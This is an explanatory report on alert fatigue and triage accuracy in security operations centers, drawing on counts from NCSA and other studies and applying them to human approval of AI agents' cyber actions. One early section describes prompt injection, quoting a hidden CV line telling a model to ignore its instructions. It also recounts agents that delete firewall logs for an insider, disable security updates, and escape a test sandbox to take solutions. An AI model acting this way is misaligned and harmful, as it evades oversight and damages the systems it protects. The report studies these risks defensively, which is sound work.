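# Alert Fatigue in Security Operations Centers and What It Predicts for Military Approval of AI Agents' Cyber Actions

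## How security operations centers review alerts and approve responses

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that watches an organization's computer networks, investigates signs of attack and responds to attacks. Its members review alerts, which are notices from security tools that some activity matches a pattern of possible attack, and decide which ones matter. They also approve or refuse actions that software proposes, such as cutting a computer off the network. Armed forces now plan to have human operators check AI agents that act on military networks. That work looks more like approving actions than reviewing alerts, but most of the research is about reviewing alerts.

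### From sensor to containment

Suppose an employee's account signs in to the company's email from Leeds and, forty minutes later, from Singapore. Either someone has stolen the password or there is a harmless explanation, such as a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a connection appear to come from another country. The email server records both sign-ins in logs. Firewalls, intrusion detection systems that compare traffic with rules, and protective software on each laptop also produce logs. *Testing SOAR Tools in Use* (Bridges, Rice and colleagues, 2022), a study led from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, describes this flow of data and mentions one center where it reached 100 gigabytes a day.

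The logs go to a central security information and event management (SIEM) system. It gathers records in different formats, compares them with rules and a baseline of normal activity, and raises an alert when something matches. Neither sign-in is unusual by itself, but a rule that links the two triggers the alert.

The alert then waits in a queue for a junior analyst, usually known as Tier 1, who performs triage, a quick first decision on whether to dismiss the alert or investigate it. The analyst follows a roughly scripted procedure, checking, for example, whether the employee has used a VPN before and whether the account did anything unusual after the second sign-in. The answers tend to be in separate tools, and Bridges and colleagues point out that the analyst has to keep a working theory in mind while moving between them. In IT-Online's *Security teams can give AI more room to act* (2026),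 Sasha Slankamenac, an architect at the company Dariel, says gathering this information takes "most of an hour" before any judgment, though this is a practitioner's impression, not a measurement.

If the explanation is harmless, the analyst closes the alert or passes it to a specialist who adjusts the rule so that it stops firing on such cases. Otherwise, the analyst escalates it. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, describes the usual division of labor, in which Tier 2 investigates incidents and Tier 3 does forensic work and hunts for intruders that no alert has revealed. Staff use a ticket to pass the case from one person to the next. Bridges and colleagues note that military centers have particular trouble here because staff rotate out and the center must keep training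 new ones.

If the password really was stolen, the next step is containment, which means limiting the attack. Many centers do this with SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) software, which follows a prepared script called a playbook. A playbook for stolen accounts might collect the sign-in history, check the Singapore address against lists of known attackers, open a ticket and disable the account. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), written with the US cybersecurity agency CISA and other partners, lists quarantining a system, blocking traffic and revoking credentials among the typical automated responses. It also warns that a badly configured platform may mistake regular behavior for an incident and isolate it. In the Leeds case, that would lock an innocent employee out of her email, but the same mistake on a server that a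 hospital or a warship depends on would do much more harm.

A center can guard against this with an approval gate, a point at which the software stops until a person approves or refuses the next action. But the gate delays the response. Slankamenac complains that a team can automate the entire investigation "and still have the response sitting with one person waiting to approve it," while the intruder carries on.

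### What an AI agent adds

Unlike a playbook, which runs steps that somebody wrote in advance, an AI agent chooses its own steps. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate issued with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a typical agent as a large language model connected to tools, outside data, memory and a planning process, so that it can pursue a loosely specified goal without continuous human intervention. Faced with the two sign-ins, an agent might look up the employee's travel bookings, conclude that the problem is the laptop and not the password, and isolate the laptop, even if nobody had written down that sequence.

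The damage an agent can do depends on its privileges, the permissions it holds on the network. One scenario in the agencies' guidance concerns an agent that installs security patches and can write anywhere in the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, erasing the evidence of the insider's activity. A playbook for patching would not have included a step for deleting logs. In another example, which involves no malicious actor, an agent with the goal of maximizing a system's uptime turns off security updates because they cause reboots.

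In 2026, models in an OpenAI test of hacking skill broke out of their intended environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the test's solutions (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). OpenAI had deliberately switched off the usual safeguards for the test, so the incident is better evidence of what such models can do than of what they do in ordinary use. The Directorate's advice included setting clear approval points for higher-risk activities.

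Unlike playbooks, AI agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an adversary plants text in material the agent reads to change what it does. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applications. An applicant hides a line in a CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate, and the model may comply. This can work because a language model predicts what comes next from a single stream of text, with no enforced boundary between its instructions and the material it is working on. David C argues that developers can make the attack harder but may never eliminate it, and that they should plan for an attacker being able to use any tool the agent can use.

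This is a problem for security centers because much of the logged data their tools read, including phishing emails, file names and web requests, comes from outsiders, some of whom are attackers. The six agencies describe a phishing email whose hidden instructions cause an email-monitoring agent to download malware. They add that an agent misused in this way leaves audit logs that look legitimate, since a trusted identity performed every action. The person approving an agent's actions may therefore see a proposal that an attacker has shaped, with a plausible reason attached.

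### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Most alerts do not reveal an attack, and better tools alone do not easily change that. Stefan Axelsson explained why in his 2000 paper *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. His argument can be illustrated with round numbers. If 1 in 10,000 of one million events belongs to an attack, a detector that catches 99% of attack events and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones will raise about 1,100 alerts, of which only 99 are for attack events.

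| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack events | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless events | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
| All events | 1,099 | 998,901 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 1,099 alerts, 99 are real, or about 9%. The detector is very accurate on each event, but harmless events are so numerous that a tiny error on them swamps the true detections. In symbols, by Bayes' theorem:

P(attack | alert) = P(attack) × P(alert | attack) ÷ [P(attack) × P(alert | attack) + P(harmless) × P(alert | harmless)]

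With the numbers above, this is 0.000099 ÷ (0.000099 + 0.0009999), again about 9%. Raising the figure substantially would require fewer false alarms. Cutting the share of harmless events wrongly flagged from 0.1% to 0.01% would raise it to about 50%, while catching every attack event would raise it only to 9.1%.

Axelsson's example was a small site with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion touching ten records. He calculated that even if a detector caught every intrusion, it could wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 100,000 harmless records if two-thirds of its alarms were to be real. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real. He assumed these intrusion rates and said that real ones were hard to obtain. A later measurement at one working center, cited in *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), tied 0.01% of daily alerts to true attacks.

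The rest of the evidence depends on measures calculated from the table. The miss rate is the share of truly harmful items that a reviewer lets through, or one minus sensitivity. Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful. Both measures apply to software as well as people. The detector has a miss rate of 1% and a precision of 9%. If an analyst reviews its alerts and escalates 150 of them, 80 of which are real, the analyst has missed 19 of the 99 real alerts. That is a miss rate of 19%, and the analyst's precision is 53%. The center as a whole has missed 20 of 100 attack events, 19 of which the detector had flagged.

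The false alarm share is the share of all alerts that are not real attacks, here 91%. Many papers call this the "false alarm rate," but many others use that term for the share of harmless events that set off an alarm, here 0.1%. Axelsson formally defines the term the second way, as *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) points out, yet he also writes of "a 50% false alarm rate of a total 100 alarms," which only makes sense the first way. In the experiment behind *Cry Wolf* (2020), an "86% false alarm rate" means that 43 of the 50 alerts on a participant's list were false. "False positive rate" is the safer name for the share of harmless events that set off an alarm.

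An alert that correctly matches its rule but has a legitimate explanation is called a benign trigger. If the Leeds employee was using a VPN, the rule worked as its writer intended, but there was no attack. A more accurate sensor would not prevent this kind of alert. The center can narrow the rule to exclude such cases, but the exclusion stays in place, so a thief who happens to use the same VPN service may not trigger an alert.

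### Why reviewers miss things

Suppose that the Singapore sign-in was a theft and the analyst closed the alert anyway. Several quite different things could have produced the mistake.

Alert fatigue is the decline in attention and care that follows long exposure to many, mostly unimportant alerts. For example, an analyst who has seen months of alerts set off by VPN users might only glance at the next one. Axelsson expected a similar effect even where there were few enough alerts to investigate in full, because the officer in charge would learn to ignore them all if only a small share were real. He compared this to the old burglars' trick of tampering with an alarm during working hours, when the staff are used to false alarms. He had no computer security experiments to support this and relied on studies of operators in power stations and other industrial plants.

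The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a target more often when targets are rare. Even a rested analyst in her first week could show it, because people who almost never see a real attack start to require more evidence before calling anything an attack, or stop searching sooner.

Vigilance can decline within a single sitting, so that an analyst misses a theft they would have caught at the start of the watch, even though the mix of alerts has stayed the same. A break may restore much of the lost vigilance.

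Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. For example, an analyst may accept a low-risk score for a sign-in that she might have examined more closely without the score. The bias can also lead a person to isolate a healthy computer because a tool labeled it infected.

These causes call for different remedies. Fewer false alarms should ease alert fatigue, and shorter watches should help with vigilance. Neither does much about automation bias, and removing false alarms reduces the prevalence effect only to the extent that real attacks become a larger share of the analyst's queue. Yet the literature often fails to separate the causes. Ndichu and colleagues say that alert fatigue emerges when any one of three quantities passes a limit the site sets: the share of alerts nobody decides on, the share of harmless alerts that analysts label malicious,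 or the fall in analysts' accuracy over a shift. The last is hard to tell from lost vigilance, and the first may only mean that the center has too few staff. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) lists "overreliance on AI" and "oversight fatigue" as risks of using AI but defines neither. The causes are also hard to separate by observing a working center, because an analyst at the end of a shift has spent hours watching a screen and has seen hundreds of false alarms and perhaps no attacks. Separating them takes an experiment that changes one condition and holds the others constant.

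### Triage and approval

An operator approving actions looks for a rare wrong one among mostly sound proposals, much as an analyst triaging alerts looks for a rare attack among false alarms. The same measures apply to both tasks. A miss in approval is a harmful action that the operator approves, just as a miss in triage is a real attack that the analyst dismisses. Precision in approval is the share of refused actions that were harmful.

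Overall accuracy reveals little about how well an operator reviews proposed responses. Slankamenac suggests that a business might accept "maybe one or two percent" of an agent's easily reversed actions turning out wrong. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 proposed actions, 10 of them wrong, an operator who approves everything without reading it is right 99% of the time but misses all 10 wrong actions, a miss rate of 100%. An operator who refuses 20 proposals, 6 of them wrong, has a miss rate of 40% and has held up 14 sound actions, perhaps during an attack.

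Security guidance tries to reduce the number of such decisions. Slankamenac would let software gather evidence or isolate a single laptop with little or no approval, but give it less authority over actions that are harder to undo or have wider effects. The Directorate likewise reserves human approval for high-impact or state-changing actions. In practice, teams differ in how much autonomy they give agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows* reports a poll of 534 security and IT leaders by the startup Strike48. In it, 47% said that people carry out or preapprove their agents' actions, and 30% said that agents act with high or full autonomy. The leaders were describing their own teams, and the poll did not measure how carefully people review the actions they preapprove.

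Real attacks are rare among alerts and harmful actions are rare among proposals, so the easy answer, dismiss or approve, is usually correct in both jobs. But a triage analyst learns to discount a tool that is mostly wrong, whereas an approver may learn to trust a system that is mostly right. The analyst also has to build a case from a bare notice, while the approver receives a finished one. A finished case takes less effort to read, but if a prompt injection has succeeded, an attacker may have shaped part of it. Delay also has different effects, because an unread alert waits in a queue while an unanswered proposal holds back a response that may already be late. Some of these differences might make approval easier than triage, and others might make it harder. The definitions alone don't show whether an analyst who misses a fifth of the attacks in a queue would also approve a fifth of the harmful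 actions.

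## Alert volume and the rarity of real attacks at one supercomputing center

Axelsson had to assume how rare intrusions were, but in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) counted them at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois. The center runs supercomputers for scientific research and has thousands of servers, more than 17,000 active users and a nine-member SOC.

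The researchers, two of whom work at the center, studied 115,617,526 alerts that the open-source network monitor Zeek raised between April 2018 and July 2022. They also reviewed the center's reports on 227 successful attacks since 2002, 11 of which happened during the period of the alerts. They call an attack a "true attack" only if the attacker broke in or did damage.

Until August 2020, Zeek raised an average of 134,738 alerts a day. That period included a wave of scanning in early 2018 by a new variant of Mirai, a network of hijacked devices. From December 2020, when the rules were better tuned, the average was 24,965 a day. Yang and colleagues sorted the alerts from this later period by cause. By then the center was also blocking some attackers automatically, and the last column excludes the alerts that the blocking system handled.

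| Cause | Alerts, Dec. 2020 to July 2022 | Share | Left for people, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| True attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% | 2 |
| Failed attack attempts | 3,948,645 | 27% | 0 |
| Benign triggers | 7,057,012 | 49% | 7,840 |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% | 5,922 |
| Total | 14,429,534 | 100% | 13,764 |

The figure for failed attempts is zero because the researchers counted only alerts that the blocking system had acted on. Any other attempts are in the "unknown" row, so 27% is a minimum. The figure for benign triggers is also a minimum, because the team, helped by two of the center's analysts, counted only clear cases. About 2.7 million of these alerts came from outside security firms testing the center's defenses, and another 2.7 million were notices that had nothing to do with attacks, mostly reports that Zeek's own logging had failed. This fits earlier interviews in which analysts said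 benign triggers caused most of their false positives.

The 0.01% figure depends heavily on a single break-in, which produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts tied to true attacks. Without it, there would have been 13 such alerts in 14.4 million, or about one in 1.1 million. Only three of the 11 attacks fell in this 19-month period, so an analyst could easily have worked there for half a year without seeing one.

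### Why nobody could read every alert

If all nine members of the team worked eight hours every day of the year and only read alerts, each would have 1,529 a day, or one every 19 seconds. With a five-day week, it would be one every 13 seconds. Before August 2020, the load was almost 15,000 alerts per person per day, which left less than two seconds for each. Even at ten minutes per alert, far less than Slankamenac's "most of an hour," a single day's 13,764 alerts would fill 287 eight-hour shifts.

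Analysts can deal with many alerts at once, since one filter can hide thousands of logging notices and hundreds of alerts may come from one scan. But even if the center had filtered out every benign trigger that the researchers later identified, 5,922 unexplained alerts a day would have remained, leaving 44 seconds for each if all nine people worked every day. The true load was higher, because Yang and colleagues had no access to alerts from protective software on individual computers or from the center's commercial tools. The team must have handled a large share of its alerts in bulk or not at all.

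### Surveys of ignored alerts

Claims about how many alerts people ignore usually come from industry surveys. One common figure is that more than a third of security managers and analysts ignore alerts when the queue is full. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, attributes it to a survey that the market research firm IDC conducted with FireEye, a security company. The survey covered 300 people in the security centers of US-based companies and 50 providers that monitor other organizations' networks. Chris Triolo, a vice president at FireEye, told the site that technology was the only way to support analysts. FireEye sold security technology, so it had a commercial reason to publicize the problem.

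The survey is decent evidence that many people in these jobs skip alerts, but it does not show how many they skip or whether any of those alerts revealed an attack. Someone who closes a thousand logging notices at once and someone who leaves a serious warning unopened could give the same answer. Respondents may also underreport skipped alerts out of embarrassment or exaggerate them when they feel overworked.

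Respondents to the same survey estimated that false positives made up 45% of alerts in companies' own centers and 53% at outside providers. These estimates are also hard to interpret, because the remaining alerts were not necessarily real attacks. At NCSA, benign triggers and failed attempts made up at least 76% of alerts, and a respondent might not call either of them a false positive.

### What the alerts caught

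Seven of the 11 attacks at NCSA set off Zeek alerts. In the other four, the intruder took over a legitimate account and then did something that caused little noticeable network activity, such as stealing credentials or sending a few phishing emails. Researchers log in to the center from all over the world, so a stolen password used from abroad does not stand out. Users discovered two of these four attacks, and the center learned of the other two through channels such as a mailing list for network administrators.

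Four misses in 11 is a rate of 36%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 69%. The detector itself missed these four attacks, so even an analyst who read every Zeek alert with perfect attention would not have found them there.

The detector did work in the break-in that produced 1,101 alerts. At 3:42 a.m. on November 10, 2021, an intruder connected to a database server on which one username had no password. Two minutes later the intruder had downloaded three files and the server had begun scanning outside machines, which set off the first alert. Over the next three and a half hours the server set off 1,100 more, 1,069 of them for attempts to log in to outside websites. The average machine on the network set off 0.14 alerts in four hours. An analyst recognized the attack and cut the server off at 7:11 a.m. The same intruder had scanned the center's network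 on five days about a month earlier and set off five alerts, but these did not stand out enough to attract attention.

A single alert can be enough to catch misuse, however. After an intruder used a stolen account to mine cryptocurrency, the center wrote a rule for that behavior. When someone later mined Bitcoin from an internal account, Zeek raised one alert about it, among 24,921 alerts that day, and the center caught the activity. An alert that almost never appears may be easier to notice than a thousand of a familiar kind. Yang and colleagues applied a related idea by scoring each machine on how rare its combination of alerts was. The machines in all three attacks since December 2020 had unusually high scores. The result is promising, but three attacks are too few to test the idea, and the researchers chose to present the measures that separated the attacks best.

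Of the 96 attacks going back to 2002 for which the reports gave both a start and a discovery time, the center discovered 66% on the day they began. Since 2011, when the center had finished a major upgrade of its logging and hired more staff, it has discovered almost all attacks within a day. Before that, some took more than 300 days to discover. In some of the slow cases, the attackers had flooded the network with traffic to distract the team from the real break-in.

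Working out what had happened took much longer, 53 days on average and 253 at most, in the 28 attacks after 2016 for which the reports gave the dates. Staffing also seems to affect when the team discovers attacks. The center operates around the clock, with fewer people at night. More attacks began outside working hours than during them, but the team discovered most attacks during working hours, with a peak between 8 and 10 a.m.

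### Blocking attackers without a person

The center's automatic blocking system, the Black Hole Router (BHR), makes the routers at the edge of the network discard all traffic from a particular address without notifying the sender. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2019) report in *CAUDIT* that the center introduced it in 2015 to block machines that guess passwords for SSH, the standard way of logging in to a remote server. They identified such machines with a honeypot, a decoy that imitated 65,536 servers that no legitimate user had a reason to contact. Over 463 days, the BHR blocked an average of 57 million SSH attempts a day.

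Since 2020, the center has also used the router to act on Zeek alerts. Between December 2020 and July 2022, it handled 6,474,204 of them, or 45%, without an analyst. About 97% of those that Yang and colleagues classed as attack attempts were for scanning, in which an attacker tries many addresses or ports in search of a way in. Most of the rest were for SSH password guessing and suspicious SSH software.

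The router was supposed to act only on patterns that indicated an attack with high confidence, but about 2.5 million of the alerts it handled, or 39%, were benign triggers, such as scans by outside security vendors. Its precision was therefore about 61%, counted in alerts. Even that figure is slightly too high, because the most persistent "attacker," active on 573 days, was an undocumented scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the router. Yang and colleagues do not report how many legitimate users the router cut off.

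A center can tolerate this error rate because a mistaken block does limited harm: it affects an address outside the network, and it expires. Cao and colleagues explain that the router releases an address after a period of inactivity, such as an hour, and blocks it again if it returns. The sample settings in *Bro Integration for BHR*, software that connects the monitor (formerly called Bro) to the router, use a default of 60 minutes. Taking one of the center's own servers offline is more serious, and a person took that step in the November 2021 attack.

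Automatic blocking can still go wrong on a larger scale. *Black Hole Routing*, a guide from ESnet, the US Department of Energy's research network, warns that it is "fairly easy to break your network if done incorrectly." Bannatwala, Krieibich and Sharma (2024) mention in *Automated Defense*, slides from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, that Sharma once blocked Facebook. They also ask how information about a mistaken block gets from the detection system to the help desk and the affected user.

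Berkeley Lab sends far fewer alerts to people than NCSA does. The same slides show about 200,000 automated blocks, 200 alarms to humans and one incident. These are round numbers, and the slides don't state the period they cover or how they were counted, though another slide lists about 200,000 blocks a day of one type. Taken at face value, one in 200 alarms sent to people was real. A center's alert volume therefore depends partly on how much it chooses to show its analysts.

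### How much of the noise comes from the rules

Better detection rules can also reduce the load. *Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen, Mulders and colleagues, 2025), a study from Eindhoven University of Technology, examined the rules at a commercial center that monitors other organizations' networks. Over 390 days, the sensors for two customers, an educational institution and an IT company, raised about 30 million alerts, and the center reported 42 incidents. Leaving aside rules that the center treated as background information, only 791 of the roughly 290,000 rules in use fired at all. About 80% of those 791 fired less than once a day, so a small minority of rules created most of the work.

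Some noisy rules detect the wrong thing. One is supposed to catch unauthorized access to the administrator page of ColdFusion, a platform for running websites, but it fires whenever anybody requests that page. Most of its false alarms involve servers that do not run ColdFusion. A better rule would fire only if the server's reply showed that it had granted access. Another rule looks for a label that programs written in the Go language attach to web requests by default. Some malware uses the label, but so does ordinary software, and a single harmless program can set off an alert with every request.

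Teuwen and colleagues inspected 54 noisy rules and derived four ways to make a rule quieter:

- Detect the malicious act itself instead of something that often accompanies it.
- Fire only if the attack succeeded.
- Limit repeated alerts about the same machines.
- Make exceptions for known harmless software.

They then compared 182 rules to estimate the effect of each. In a group of 81 rules for attacks on public-facing software, those that detected the act itself raised about 0.1 false alerts a day each, compared with 0.5 for the others. Among nine rules for a flaw in the logging software Log4j, limits on repetition cut alerts by 99%. Exceptions had no statistically significant effect, though few of the rules contained any. In three of the six groups, rules written broadly enough to catch variants of an attack raised significantly more alerts, which suggests that better coverage often means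 more noise.

To test the approach, one of the center's analysts rewrote a selection of noisy rules. Over 27 days of live operation, the new versions raised 167,245 fewer alerts than the old ones, a reduction of 98%. The 98% reduction applies only to the rewritten rules, so the center's total workload fell by less.

The evidence that the new rules maintained coverage is weaker. Teuwen and colleagues tested them on a public dataset of simulated attacks from 2017, and the new rules caught the same successful attacks as the old ones. But the dataset contains only a few types of attack that the rules could detect, and a simulation cannot show what they would miss on a live network. The new rules also ignore many failed attempts by design. At NCSA, they would not have raised alerts for the five scans in the weeks before the November 2021 break-in, although nobody acted on those scans.

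Switching off old rules, a common way to reduce noise, looks riskier than rewriting them. Ten of the 42 incidents triggered only rules that nobody had updated for more than two years. Another four triggered only rules at most a week old, so a center also needs to keep adding new ones.

### The limits of one open network

NCSA's network is more exposed than most because outside researchers need to reach its machines, so parts of it lack the strict firewall that a company would have. According to Sharma's *Network Traffic Analysis* (2023), Berkeley Lab has no border firewall for similar reasons, as its scientists move huge amounts of data and collaborate worldwide. An open network probably produces more alerts about scanning than a closed one, so a typical company might have a smaller alert queue and a lower share of failed attempts.

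The rarity of real attacks does not seem to be limited to open networks. NCSA had one known successful attack for every 10.5 million alerts over the whole study, and the commercial center in the Eindhoven study had one incident for about every 700,000. The two centers use different tools and define incidents differently, but at both an analyst would have to go through a very large number of alerts to find one real attack.

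Yang and colleagues point out that NCSA also runs government and military applications and monitors some closed parts of the network that hold sensitive data. They do not report the alerts from those parts separately, so their figures can't show whether a closed military network would have fewer alerts or a larger share of real attacks among them.

There may have been more than 11 successful attacks, since those are only the ones that somebody eventually found. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the 3.4 million unexplained alerts could include attacks that the team missed. In such cases the detector would have flagged an attack that people failed to recognize, but nobody can tell from the records how often that happened.

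## Shortcuts in triage found by interviews and observation

The counts from NCSA show that its team could not have read every alert. To learn how analysts decide which ones to close quickly, researchers have interviewed SOC staff and watched them investigate alerts.

### What analysts mean by a false positive

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and then interviewed 21 people from seven SOCs for about an hour each. Five of the SOCs were in the UK, one was in Bulgaria and one was in India. Five of the seven monitored other organizations' networks. The researchers found participants through senior managers they already knew, so the sample is not random.

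In the survey, 14 of the 20 respondents agreed that their tools often raised alerts when nothing had happened, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. But they were split on whether intrusion detection systems were inadequate for detecting attacks, with six agreeing and seven disagreeing. The paper's title comes from a lead analyst who said in an interview that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives" and that the team had to look at them anyway. Other interviewees distinguished between alerts in which the tool was wrong and benign triggers, in which it correctly detected activity that turned out to be harmless. This distinction helps to explain why people who complained about false positives did not always blame the tools.

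A manager described a customer that sells a "drop table," which he assumed was a fold-down side table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes data, so every sale sets off an alert for an attack on the database. The center can't switch the rule off because it would then miss real attacks of that kind. The manager also described rules that correctly find outdated copies of Java at companies that have many of them.

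Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that the 99% consisted mostly of benign triggers. However, the 99% was one person's estimate, and their conclusion is also based on interviewees' impressions. The count at NCSA only partly supports that conclusion, since benign triggers made up about half of the alerts there.

To decide whether an alert is real, analysts gather logs and then rely heavily on what they know about the network and its owner. One had learned to look up a customer's working week because the team had once misread a lack of traffic on a Friday. Another team investigated heavy traffic to an unfamiliar company before learning that the customer had recently bought it. Facts like these can settle a case in seconds, but they are rarely in the alert, and the analyst may have no access to them. One interviewee said that some customers' network diagrams were classified so highly that an analyst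 would never see them. Military centers would probably have the same difficulty.

Analysts also judge an alert by the tool that raised it. Some commercial tools have secret detection logic and give only a one-sentence description of each alert. An incident responder told Alahmadi and colleagues that he couldn't have "really high respect" for a tool that didn't show why it had fired. A lead analyst said that without the underlying network data he could not confirm whether anything bad had happened, and the researchers report that such uncertainty leads analysts to take no action. The interviewees had more faith in rules they had written for a particular network.

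Commercial pressure can have the opposite effect. Analysts at centers that serve outside customers fear looking incompetent or incurring fines, so they may forward any alert they are unsure about to the customer, who then has to sort the real threats from the false alarms.

### Why another group of practitioners seemed less worried

Three years earlier, Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*. They interviewed eight analysts and ten managers from six industries, including airlines, finance and education. Fifteen of the 18 said false positives were not a major issue. (The introduction says none of the 18 considered them one, but the detailed results show that three did.) A much more common complaint, raised by 71% of analysts and 60% of managers, was that the center could not see every device on its network.

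All the interviewees dealt with false positives by adjusting rules by hand when a false alert came up. One manager called this "a balancing act." He said he could eliminate every false positive if asked, but would then miss some real attacks.

Benign triggers may explain why the two studies differ. Someone who defines a false positive as a mistake by the tool would not count an alert about outdated Java, and could receive thousands of them while saying that false positives were under control. The split over detection systems in the 2022 survey also fits this explanation.

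This explanation is plausible but hard to confirm. Kokulu and colleagues define a false positive as legitimate activity that a system labels malicious, which would include benign triggers. One of their interviewees also seemed to use the term broadly, since he said the false positive ratio rose when employees did things they should not. The samples also differ, since 13 of the 18 people in the 2019 study worked in their own organization's SOC, where it is probably easier to adjust rules and ask colleagues about odd activity, while most of the centers in the 2022 study served outside customers. The mix of managers and analysts probably doesn't explain the different findings, because managers in the 2019 study were no less likely than analysts to call false positives a problem.

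Someone has to close these alerts, whatever they are called. An analyst who has closed the same benign trigger fifty times has learned, mostly correctly, that the rule tends to fire for harmless reasons. The danger is that the analyst will assume the same about the one alert that has a harmful cause.

### What junior analysts look at and what they skip

Interviews depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. For *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert* (2025), Kersten, Beelen and colleagues instead watched five junior analysts at a commercial SOC in the Netherlands. The analysts were interns from a cybersecurity master's program with about three months' experience. Each investigated 80 alerts while thinking aloud, and the researchers recorded and coded the analysts' comments.

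Each of the 200 alerts went to two analysts, for a total of 400 investigations. The researchers drew 178 of the alerts from the center's normal flow. The other 22 came from ten attacks they staged by replaying recorded malware traffic into the center's sensors. For each investigation, they noted whether the analyst had considered each of four kinds of evidence.

| Kind of evidence | Attack alerts (44 investigations) | Other alerts (356 investigations) |
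|---|---|---|
| What the rule detects and whether it matters on this network | 80% | 49% |
| Related alerts, including earlier ones of the same kind | 50% | 48% |
| What the computer involved was doing | 98% | 97% |
| Signs of the attack itself, such as a known malicious address | 89% | 54% |

Analysts almost always looked at the activity of the computer involved, but they considered related alerts in only half of the investigations, even when the alert came from an attack. In 22% of investigations, they relied on memory for information about related alerts instead of looking it up. One analyst said of a password-guessing attempt that it "happens quite often," but analysts hardly ever checked the system to see how often an alert had fired before.

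Some of these shortcuts were sensible. In 24 investigations of harmless alerts, the analyst cited a "404" reply as a reason for closing the case. This reply means that the requested page did not exist, so a computer that seemed to be visiting a malicious site had received nothing from that page, and it hardly mattered who owned the site.

Other investigations were just disorderly. Some analysts tended to work from the rule outward, while others kept switching between kinds of evidence. One of them opened a log, looked up an address in it, realized it was the wrong log and started again, eight times in one investigation.

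These figures may overstate how much the analysts skipped, because someone thinking aloud can check something without mentioning it. The research group also set its own standard for a complete investigation. The experiment had far more attacks than a real queue, where an analyst who expects to find nothing might skip more. The results from five interns at one center may not apply to experienced staff.

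### A tool that prompts analysts for missing evidence

The list of four kinds of evidence came from earlier work at the same center. In *‘Give Me Structure’*, Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023) worked with three senior analysts to turn it into a four-step procedure, which they tested on ten junior analysts. Those who followed it were 2.5 times as likely to judge an alert accurately as those who worked as usual. The 2025 paper describes the same result as a 167% increase in the odds of a correct verdict. That is a smaller change than it sounds, since it would take an analyst who is normally right 80% of the time to about 91%.

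For the 2025 study, the researchers built the procedure into the software that the center's analysts use. A panel above the list of alerts has a tab for each kind of evidence. The panel fills in simple facts automatically, offers ready-made searches, such as one for how often the alert has fired before, and lets the analyst tick off each step. It suggests an order for the steps, which the analyst can ignore.

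About a year after the first experiment, four new interns used the tool on 18 of the original alerts, ten of them from attacks. Two interns investigated each alert, for a total of 36 investigations. With the tool, the interns considered related alerts in all of their investigations of attack alerts, compared with 50% in the earlier group, and in 75% of their investigations of harmless alerts, compared with 48%. The median number of actions needed to investigate an attack alert fell significantly, from 8 without the tool to 5.5 with it (p = 0.031 in a one-sided test). It did not fall significantly for harmless alerts.

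The evidence for the tool is suggestive at best. Kersten and colleagues did not assign analysts to the two groups at random, so the second group may already have been more methodical. With only four people using the tool, one or two unusual analysts could account for much of the difference. The interns also knew they were testing a new tool, and its tabs matched the categories the researchers used to score the interns.

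The researchers conclude that analysts became more efficient without losing quality, but they counted actions and evidence and did not report how many verdicts were right in either group. More evidence does not always help. One intern found that no connection had succeeded, which was enough to close the case, but went on to investigate the attacker's address and learned nothing useful. The intern then closed the alert for the original reason and admitted not really understanding the attack.

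### Right verdicts without reasons

Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, checked analysts' verdicts and asked for their reasons. In April 2025, they gave 12 full-time analysts at a SOC in the German-speaking part of Europe six cases from the center's own records. The analysts had their usual tools and 30 minutes, about five minutes a case, to decide whether each case was a real security problem and explain why in their own words.

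Of the 72 verdicts, 60 (83%) were correct. Only 22 of those 60 came with a valid explanation. Another 35 had an explanation that was wrong or too vague, and three had none.

The size of the gap depended on the case. In one, the center's own vulnerability scanner had set off the alerts. All 12 analysts recognized this as harmless, and eight explained why. In another, a firewall rule explicitly allowed developers to make the connections that had caused the alerts. Eleven analysts correctly called it a false alarm, but only one gave an acceptable reason. Another analyst wrote "download Ubuntu," but the center regards such software downloads as suspicious, so this was a reason to investigate further rather than close the case.

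The 83% figure is less impressive than it looks because the researchers classed four of the six cases as false alarms, so an analyst who called everything a false alarm would have scored 67%. The paper also lists one case as a false alarm but describes it in a footnote as a true one. If the footnote is right, nine verdicts that the researchers marked correct were wrong and three that they marked wrong were correct, which would reduce the total to 54 of 72, or 75%. Of the 24 verdicts on the two clearly real cases, four were wrong and one was blank, but two cases are too few to produce a useful miss rate.

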